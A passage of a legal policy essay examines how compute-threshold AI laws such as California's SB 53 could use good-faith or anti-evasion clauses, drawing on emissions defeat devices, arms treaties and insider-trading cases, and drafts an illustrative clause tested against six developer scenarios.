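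In 1998 seven makers of diesel truck engines settled with the US government, at a cost of about $1 billion, over software that let nitrogen oxide emissions rise during motorway driving. Volkswagen's software went further. It recognised the official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned the emissions controls down the rest of the time. Some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. The company admitted this in September 2015, pleaded guilty in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties, on top of much larger sums for buying back and repairing cars.

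Software that detected the emissions test was indefensible, but European carmakers had a better argument for "thermal windows", which reduced exhaust gas recirculation outside a range of temperatures. In the cars the EU's Court of Justice considered in July 2022, recirculation worked fully only between 15 and 33 °C and below an altitude of 1,000 metres. The makers argued that this protected the engine, but the court had already held in 2020 that the exception for engine protection covers only sudden and exceptional damage, not ordinary wear. In 2022 it added that a device that would have to operate for most of the year in normal driving could not qualify, so the judges did not need to decide whether the engineers had meant to cheat.

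Intent still mattered when buyers in Germany sought compensation. For years the Federal Court of Justice generally rejected claims over thermal windows because buyers could not show that the maker had deliberately and immorally harmed them. After a further EU ruling in 2023, the court accepted negligence as enough and set damages at 5% to 15% of the purchase price. Relaxing the test from bad intent to negligence thus led to liability for the same software.

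Of the repairs, changing how emissions were measured probably did the most for air quality. The EU began requiring carmakers to disclose their emission strategies to the approval authorities, and from September 2017 it tested new models on the road. In later roadside measurements, diesel cars approved under the road test had much lower nitrogen oxide emissions than earlier ones.

A definition modelled on defeat devices would depend on the effect of the AI developer's change, not on the developer's memos. If the redesigned model was as capable as the one it replaced and only the counted compute had fallen, the developer would have to show that the change qualified for an exception.

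### Treaties

Treaties rely on loyalty more openly than other laws do because often no court can enforce their wording. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires states to perform their treaties in good faith.

SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979 to limit long-range nuclear weapons, included an explicit duty not to circumvent the treaty. In Article XII, each side undertook not to do so "through any other state or states, or in any other manner". The Soviet Union was worried that the United States would pass weapons or designs, especially for cruise missiles, to its European allies, which the treaty did not bind. It had wanted an outright ban on transfers, but the United States refused. The United States told its allies that the article only made explicit a duty any treaty party already had and would not disturb existing military cooperation. The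 two sides had agreed on wording broad enough to hide their disagreement about transfers to allies, the main case at issue.

The Senate never approved SALT II, but both governments said they would respect its limits. President Reagan abandoned them in 1986. His administration's main accusations against the Soviet Union concerned specific provisions, such as those on new missile types and encoding test data, rather than Article XII.

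The START treaty of 1991 replaced the vague undertaking with a ban on transferring the weapons it covered to other countries, and exempted existing patterns of cooperation. It also gave each side the right to inspect the other's bases. Both countries met its limits by the end of 2001, though this was probably due more to the end of the Cold War than to the drafting. An AI rule could likewise name a foreseeable way to evade it, such as buying data from a friendly company.

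### How intent is proved

Prosecutors cannot see a person's purpose directly, so they infer it from documents, timing, missing explanations and witnesses. The case of Terren Peizer, who ran the health-care company Ontrak, involved the first three. It was the first American insider-trading prosecution based entirely on Rule 10b5-1 plans.

In spring 2021 Ontrak's largest customer was threatening to leave. Court documents reported by Fortune (2025) show that Peizer texted "What a nightmare" on 1 May and began looking into ways to sell his shares three days later. In August he adopted a second plan to sell shares, about an hour after the company's negotiator confirmed that the contract would probably end. According to the Justice Department's *Former CEO and Chairman of Florida-Based Publicly Traded Health Care Company Sentenced*, he refused any waiting period despite warnings from two brokers,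 a senior colleague and lawyers, and started selling the next trading day. The customer's departure became public six days after he adopted the second plan, and the share price fell by more than 44%. A wish to diversify his savings would not explain why he hurried.

A jury convicted Peizer in 2024 and a judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison. President Trump gave him a full pardon on 16 January 2026 (the department's case page, *United States v. Terren S. Peizer*). In March the trial judge dismissed the judgment and vacated the forfeiture order, according to his lawyers at King & Spalding (2026). The SEC dropped its civil case in August, citing its discretion (Willkie, *SEC dismisses insider trading case against former healthcare CEO*, 2026). Although the evidence of intent satisfied a jury, a good-faith rule's power to deter also depends on whether officials are willing to enforce it.

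A waiting period can weaken the evidence from timing without making a plan honest. In January 2026 New York's attorney general sued a former biotechnology executive who had adopted a plan while allegedly aware of contamination in a vaccine factory. The plan imposed a 60-day wait, but the problem was still secret when the sales began. The state used its Martin Act, which does not require proof of intent, according to Mondaq's *Prosecuting Like Its 2007?*

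Documents become scarcer once firms know that investigators will read them. Volkswagen employees deleted thousands of files as the investigation approached. But one employee, against his supervisors' instructions, told California officials about the software in August 2015. Insiders are particularly useful when a firm has an innocent explanation ready, because they know which reason the managers discussed first.

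A company's own rules can also count against its staff. Honigsberg and Jackson discuss a case in which an executive bought shares in a rival firm after learning that his employer was about to be sold. The court relied partly on the employer's trading policy to find that he might have breached a duty.

### Presuming the purpose

A presumption can replace some of this proof if the law infers the purpose from a fact that inspectors can establish.

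A draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction, contains a presumption of intent that is almost as strong as possible. Article IV would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and post-training runs above 10^23 unless an international agency authorised them. Under Article II, development that breaks these limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim" of creating superintelligence, and the article provides no way to rebut the assumption.

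Suppose a hospital group trained a medical model with 2 × 10^24 operations without asking for permission. The treaty would presume that the group was pursuing superintelligence, though nobody would seriously think so. The drafters could answer that the group should have applied for one of the treaty's exemptions for activities such as medical technology. The presumption also saves inspectors from arguing with a government about its motives, a dispute that would be nearly impossible to settle while the training continued.

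But the presumption of purpose applies only once a party crosses the numerical threshold. A state that trained with 9 × 10^23 operations and obtained the same ability by generating data separately might not trigger it, depending on how the agency counted that data. The presumption therefore helps when a party has crossed the threshold and disputes why, but not when a party has deliberately stayed below it, as in the AI developer's case. To reach that developer, a drafter would have to attach the presumption to some other fact, such as a late change that lowered the count but left the model's ability intact.

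### Good faith in current AI law

Current AI laws mostly use good faith to protect people and firms. SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage it. Large frontier developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. Both bans exempt a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", according to the text in AGORA.

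That exemption requires both honest belief and reasonable conduct. A developer that sincerely but carelessly called its model harmless would lose the protection, and so would one that made a defensible statement it did not believe. The exemption does not require loyalty to the act's purpose. It would also be irrelevant to the developer that moved its operations into synthetic data, because redesigning a training run is not a statement. Even a false compute figure might fall outside the ban, since it is not obviously a statement about catastrophic risk.

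The act also uses good faith to protect employees. A large frontier developer must provide an anonymous internal channel for staff who believe in good faith that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger or that it has broken the law. According to the digest in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), employees who go to the state's attorney general or a federal authority need "reasonable cause to believe" this to be protected. An honest but poorly grounded worry is therefore enough for the internal channel but may not protect an employee who reports it outside the company.

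The European Commission used a good-faith standard to give companies time to comply with its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. It published the code in July 2025, shortly before the AI Act's duties for these models began. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The Commission announced that for the first year it would consider signatories that had yet to carry out every commitment to be acting in good faith, not to have broken the code, and would work with them toward full compliance. That year ended in August 2026, when the Commission's power to fine providers began.

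The Commission assumed that any company that signed the code was acting in good faith, so it did not have to examine motives. This made the arrangement quick to administer and gave companies a reason to sign. But a signatory that was delaying could claim the same benefit as one that was working hard to comply, at least until the Commission asked what each had done.

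## Whether a good-faith clause can work for AI developers

A developer that trains the same model with fewer operations saves money and frees chips for other work, so it would want to use less compute even if no law mentioned it. Edwards Lifesciences had no such reason to split one payment into two, which it did to escape a merger review. An AI developer that ends up below 10^26 operations will almost always have a legitimate reason to give, and often it will be the real one, as it apparently was for Anthropic's 2026 Claude models.

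### Five tests and three training plans

Suppose a developer in California plans a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Avoiding the state's act would save it $20 million, the invented compliance cost from the red-teaming example. Any one of three changes would bring the counted total below 10^26 without making the model worse. The $56 million in the table is the cost of renting chips for 4 × 10^25 operations at the earlier price of $2 per chip-hour, and the other figures are invented.

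| Change ($ million) | Gain apart from the act | Extra cost | Saved by escaping the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster training algorithm | 56 | 10 | 20 |
| Model-written data, much better than the old data | 30 | 5 | 20 |
| Model-written data, slightly better than the old data | 22 | 25 | 20 |

Without the act, the developer would adopt the faster algorithm or the much better data. It would turn down the slightly better data, which loses $3 million. The act turns that loss into a gain of $17 million, so a fair test would catch only the slightly better data.

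| Test | Faster algorithm | Much better data | Slightly better data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape was the sole purpose | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught |
| Escape was the main purpose | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught |
| Escape was one of the main purposes | Probably caught | Probably caught | Caught |
| The count fell and the model's ability did not | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| The developer would have chosen differently without the threshold | Not caught | Not caught | Caught |

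Looking only at the main purpose fails because the slightly better data is worth $22 million and escaping the act only $20 million. Quality then counts as the main purpose, even though the plan would not be worth doing if the act did not exist. Asking whether escape was one of the main purposes catches the faster algorithm too, or at least leaves its engineers unsure, since $20 million is a large amount compared with $56 million. A test of effect alone, like the one for emissions defeat devices, treats every efficiency gain as avoidance.

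The last test gives the right answer, and the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) already uses a version of it to protect whistleblowers. An employee who sues over retaliation must show that their report probably contributed to the employer's action. The developer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a stricter standard, that it would have acted the same way for "legitimate, independent reasons". This order of proof would work well for training plans. The regulator would only have to show that escape played a part, and the developer, which holds the evidence, would have to show that escape made no difference. The stricter standard would work less well, because engineers can't predict a dataset's value with much confidence and an honest developer might fail to meet it.

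The same-choice test still depends on the developer's own figures. If the developer had valued the slightly better data at $26 million, the plan would pass, and few regulators could prove that its engineers had overestimated the value by 18%. The test will catch plans that make no engineering sense, but it will miss some that nearly make sense.

It helps to compare the operations counted toward the threshold with the total that the developer's chips perform, and this requires no evidence of motive. If a faster algorithm cuts the count by 4 × 10^25 operations, the chips also perform 4 × 10^25 fewer. When a model writes the training data, the count falls even though the chips still perform the operations. A regulator could see the difference in job records.

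Pistillo and Villalobos would separate legitimate fine-tuning from "disguised model retraining" by quantity, using their 15% rule, without considering motive. They note that the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models at the end of 2024. No agency could ask why each of them exists, so a purpose test is realistic only for the few developers that work near the threshold.

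A general duty of good faith toward the act's aim would be harder to apply than any of these tests, because SB 53 has more than one aim. The legislature wanted to track the frontier of AI research while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", so a developer that deliberately kept its models just behind the frontier could claim to be doing what the legislature intended.

### Fair notice

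American courts can strike down a law so vague that people have to guess what it forbids. A purpose clause invites that challenge, since a developer could count its operations correctly and still break the law. Legal writing on compute thresholds has dealt more with what to count, but the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) touches on the problem in its comments on the draft of California's 2025 expert report. LawAI recommends judging a definition by whether it tracks risk, resists circumvention, is clear and can adapt. A purpose clause makes a definition harder to circumvent but less clear.

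The Supreme Court tolerates more vagueness in business regulation than in criminal law. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), it reasoned that companies plan ahead, can read the relevant law and may be able to ask an agency what it means. It added that requiring intent can make a vague law fairer. This reasoning applies to a company planning a training run that costs over $100 million.

The Supreme Court is less forgiving when an agency surprises people. In 2012 it set aside the Federal Communications Commission's findings against the Fox and ABC networks over brief indecency because the agency had changed its policy after the broadcasts. Justice Neil Gorsuch argued in 2018 that vague civil laws deserve no more leniency than vague criminal ones, so the Court's tolerance of them may not last. A purpose clause with advance rulings and published examples would probably survive today, but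 a bare duty to respect the purposes of the act might not.

Under the July U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act, a change to a threshold takes effect at least 180 days after publication and applies only to later obligations. To give firms notice, a regulator could apply the same two rules to any new example that widens a purpose clause.

A lost case would also do limited damage in California. SB 53 is severable, so if a court struck out one provision, the rest would stand, including the 10^26 definition. The act is already uncertain, because courts must construe it liberally "to effectuate its purposes", and a judge could combine that instruction with the open-ended list of counted compute to include compute used for synthetic data. Developers have no advance ruling or safe harbour to reduce that risk.

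### Who would judge a training plan

A second objection is that officials who have never trained a model can't tell a good training decision from a contrived one. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California's act has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement will rest on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* accepts that frontier companies hold much of the relevant expertise, and concludes that California must strengthen its system for evaluating those companies.

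Few people could do this work, and AI companies also want to hire them. One contributor to the Carnegie report has since joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another contributor now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53.

Officials could apply a well-drafted clause without judging whether a new architecture was wise. They would compare the counted operations with the operations the chips performed, then read the developer's own cost estimates for the alternatives it rejected. An accountant with a technical adviser could do most of this.

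Legislators have designed bodies that could supply the adviser. The FRONTIER Act's July text provides for independent verification organisations, private assessors that the Commerce Department would license under conflict-of-interest rules. An organisation would lose its licence if changes in technology made its methods obsolete. California's *SB 1047* (2024), which was vetoed, would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with seats for the AI industry, the open-source community and experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety. No member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated. Such a board could give an opinion on each disputed plan, much as the UK's anti-abuse panel does.

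Federal officials would have less freedom than British ones, though. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, federal judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. A developer could contest the meaning of "main purpose" in court from the start, and the agency's technical staff would give it an advantage only on questions of fact.

### Efficient research and selective enforcement

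*Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a law-journal note, points out that new architectures keep making training more efficient. A purpose clause that made research on them legally suspect would burden work that is valuable regardless of the threshold.

The savings from using less compute limit this danger. Halving a run of 1.6 × 10^26 operations saves about $112 million in chip rental at the earlier price, more than five times the hypothetical compliance cost. No developer would give that up for fear of an inquiry, though it might delay publishing the method or have lawyers sit in on design meetings. A safe harbour based on real totals would remove most of this fear, because the developer could qualify without explaining itself. A list of approved techniques would work less well, because developers could relabel other activities to fit it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* divides algorithmic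 progress into better use of data and parameters, better training algorithms and new architectures, and each of these categories is broad enough to allow such relabelling.

Selective enforcement is a harder objection to answer. Under California's SB 53, only the attorney general, who is elected, can sue for penalties, and there are few companies to sue. A clause that depends on motive would let an official investigate a company that had counted its compute correctly. The White House has already pressed Anthropic to limit access to a model without a concrete threshold to cite. A regulator could publish its rulings and its reasons for dropping cases, so that developers could compare their treatment, and a court could require a board's opinion before any penalty. But everyone in the industry could guess which company had asked for a ruling, so publishing it would reveal a good deal. With so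 few cases, a developer would also struggle to prove that officials had singled it out. Anyone who distrusts the officials in charge therefore has a good reason to prefer a numerical threshold without a good-faith clause.

### Pretexts

A developer that knows about a purpose clause will write memos praising the quality of its data. Those memos might be sincere, since people come to believe in the projects they work on.

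A same-choice test is harder to satisfy with a memo than a test of stated purpose. The developer would need a cost comparison of the old and new plans from before the decision, and its engineers would have to trust it enough to build on it. An investigator could then check whether the company used the same kind of data in its next project, when the threshold was not at stake. SB 1047 would have required a chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign a yearly statement of compliance. Requiring a similar signature on the reasons for a plan would make a pretext personally risky for the person best able to recognise one.

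Employees are the other safeguard, but SB 53's whistleblower chapter covers only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who watched managers redesign a run to stay under 10^26 would probably not qualify. California's general whistleblower law, which the act leaves in place, protects other employees who report violations, but redesigning a run to stay under the threshold isn't a violation. If a good-faith clause made it a violation, the general law would protect an engineer who reported it.

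### An illustrative clause

The author drafted the following clause, and no legislature has considered it. It assumes a law that defines frontier models the way California's does.

1. Operations by a developer, its affiliates, its contractors and anyone acting in concert with them count together, including those spent on any earlier model of theirs whose weights the new model reuses.
2. A developer must not take a step mainly to escape this Act. A step breaks this rule if escape contributed to the choice and the developer cannot show that it would have chosen the same without the threshold. The regulator adds back the operations that the step removed from the count.
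3. Paragraph 2 does not apply if the step reduces the operations that everyone named in paragraph 1 actually spends on developing the model by at least three-quarters of the reduction in the count.
4. Given a full description of a plan, the regulator must rule on it within 30 days. The ruling holds while the description stays accurate.
5. A developer whose project exceeds half the threshold must keep its compute estimates, the alternatives it considered and its dated reasons for five years.
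6. A developer that breaks paragraph 2 takes on the Act's duties from the date of the finding. A developer that misstated its compute, plans or reasons takes them on from the start of training and owes up to 30% of the cost of the model's compute.

Paragraph 2 gives the regulator more power than the merger rule gives the FTC, because the regulator can add back operations that the definition leaves out. Paragraph 3 makes that tolerable. It requires only three-quarters because inventing an efficient method takes experiments, which also use operations. A developer could abuse this margin by combining a real saving with a cut that isn't one, up to a quarter of the total.

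The penalty in paragraph 6 borrows from SB 1047, which would have fined developers up to 10% of a model's compute cost for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and up to 30% for later ones. On a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, 30% is about $50 million. If lying saves a developer $20 million when undetected but costs it $50 million when discovered, lying becomes unprofitable once the chance of discovery passes about 28%. With a single $1 million penalty, the most that SB 53 allows for one violation, lying would stay profitable until the chance of discovery reached about 95%. Illinois also caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million and allows $3 million for later ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. SB 53's penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so if the clause were added to that act without other changes, developers with less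 than $500 million in revenue would face no penalty under it.

In 2024 the Supreme Court held that defendants are entitled to a jury when the SEC seeks fraud penalties. Federal drafters would have to allow for this ruling, because an agency that accused a developer of misstating its reasons would probably have to go to court as well.

The milder half of paragraph 6 would let a developer openly try a doubtful plan and avoid the duties until the finding, by which time it might have replaced the model. That matters little when the duties are to publish and report. If the law could block a release, the drafter should extend the backdated duties to developers that never asked for a ruling.

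### Six cases

The table applies California's present definition, then the illustrative clause. All operations are in units of 10^25, so the threshold is 10.

| Case | Definition alone | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| A new algorithm halves a run from 16 to 8 | Does not catch it | Does not catch it |
| A foreign affiliate trains a teacher with 9, and the developer trains a student with 4 | Does not catch it | Catches it if the group would otherwise have trained one large model |
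| A run stops at 9.9 and resumes as a "new model" with 3 more | Catches it | Also catches it |
| A developer releases a base model made with 8, and someone extends it with 4 | Catches it if the same developer does both | Also catches a partner, but not a stranger |
| A developer cuts training from 12 to 6 and lets the model compute for longer on each answer | Does not catch it | Does not catch it |
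| A developer picks a utilisation figure that gives 9.0 when the true total is 10.8 | Covers the model, but nobody may find out | Makes the false figure easier to prove and costlier |

**The faster algorithm** reduces the counted and actual operations by the same amount, so paragraph 3 protects it. If the resulting model is dangerous, the threshold is too high, and a clause about motive can't correct that. DeepSeek's models raise the same problem, with no suggestion that the company was trying to avoid the threshold. The Carnegie Endowment wrote in 2025 that the company's latest models would fall below California's threshold, although US government testing had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable American models.

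A purpose test is most needed when an affiliate trains the teacher model. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue but not their compute, and none of the usual counting rules includes a teacher's training. Paragraph 1 doesn't cover this case, because the student learns from the teacher's outputs and reuses none of its weights. Under paragraph 2, the regulator could add the teacher's operations to the student's, for a total of 1.3 × 10^26, if the group had split one planned model in two. If the affiliate already sold the teacher as a product, the group could show that it would have trained the teacher anyway, and the student would stay outside the act.

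A rule in the definition could deal with stronger teacher models more simply, as the original distillation clause in New York's RAISE Act did. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes distillation under that act as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. If the affiliate's teacher had taken 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train, that clause could have covered the student without an inquiry into motive.

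Investigating the affiliate would be difficult because its records would be abroad. Illinois requires developers to file an ownership statement each year and whenever their ownership materially changes, so a regulator would at least know who the affiliates are. Paragraph 2 puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a group that couldn't or wouldn't produce the affiliate's planning documents would be unable to show that it would have made the same choice.

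How the resumed run is counted depends on a few words. California's SB 53 counts modifications that the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model", so the resumed model has used 1.29 × 10^26 operations whatever its name. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, counts the original run "of such model" and later changes that its developer makes "to such model". It also defines a model as a particular set of weights. A developer could therefore argue that the resumed run produced different weights, and so a different model whose original run used only 3 × 10^25 operations. The July text of the FRONTIER Act uses SB 53's wording, which removes the argument.

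The open base model's compute also counts under the definition when one developer does both stages, since neither SB 53 nor the clause exempts open weights. If a partner does the second stage by arrangement, paragraph 1 adds the two together because they are acting in concert. If a stranger downloads the weights and extends them, nobody is engaged in avoidance, so a law meant to cover the result needs a rule for modifiers, such as Europe's. The stranger added half as much compute as the original training took, which is more than the one-third at which Europe treats a modifier as a provider.

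**The move to inference** escapes the clause because the developer really does train with fewer operations, which paragraph 3 protects. Removing that protection would not help much. The move would usually pass the same-choice test too, because customers and the developer would both have good reasons to want a model that can think for longer on hard questions. The clause would apply only if the developer used the extra computing to generate training data, because those operations would then be part of developing the model.

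In the earlier example, a developer with a cluster of 30,000 H100s could assume utilisation of either 35% or 42%. Whether the law applies depends on the true total, regardless of whether the developer was trying to avoid it. But a convenient figure is easier to defend when, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds* observes, there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute and estimates typically cover only the final pre-training run. A measurement rule would remove most of the choice, and paragraph 5 would then preserve the developer's own earlier estimates. If its planning documents assumed 42% and its count assumed 35%, the regulator could use the difference as evidence, and the developer would face the heavier consequences in paragraph 6.

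### What to write into the definition

The definition should cover the resumed run, the open base model and the utilisation figure, with aggregation and measurement rules that apply whatever the developer intended. Paragraph 1 is in effect part of a definition, and it would be the most useful paragraph for California to adopt now.

Of these cases, only the affiliate's teacher model needs the ban in paragraph 2. Similar schemes would need it too, such as buying data from a friendly company that isn't provably acting in concert with the developer, or generating training material in a way the drafters didn't foresee. In each, the work is still done somewhere for the developer's benefit but is no longer counted. That isn't true of efficient algorithms and longer inference, which call for the remedies for an outdated threshold, such as a designation power.

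Paragraph 2 would help in only one case in six, and it would bring rulings, records and disputes over motive. A legislature could reasonably leave it out while the duties are mostly to publish and report. If Congress creates a regulator that can block a release, the paragraph would be worth including despite those burdens.
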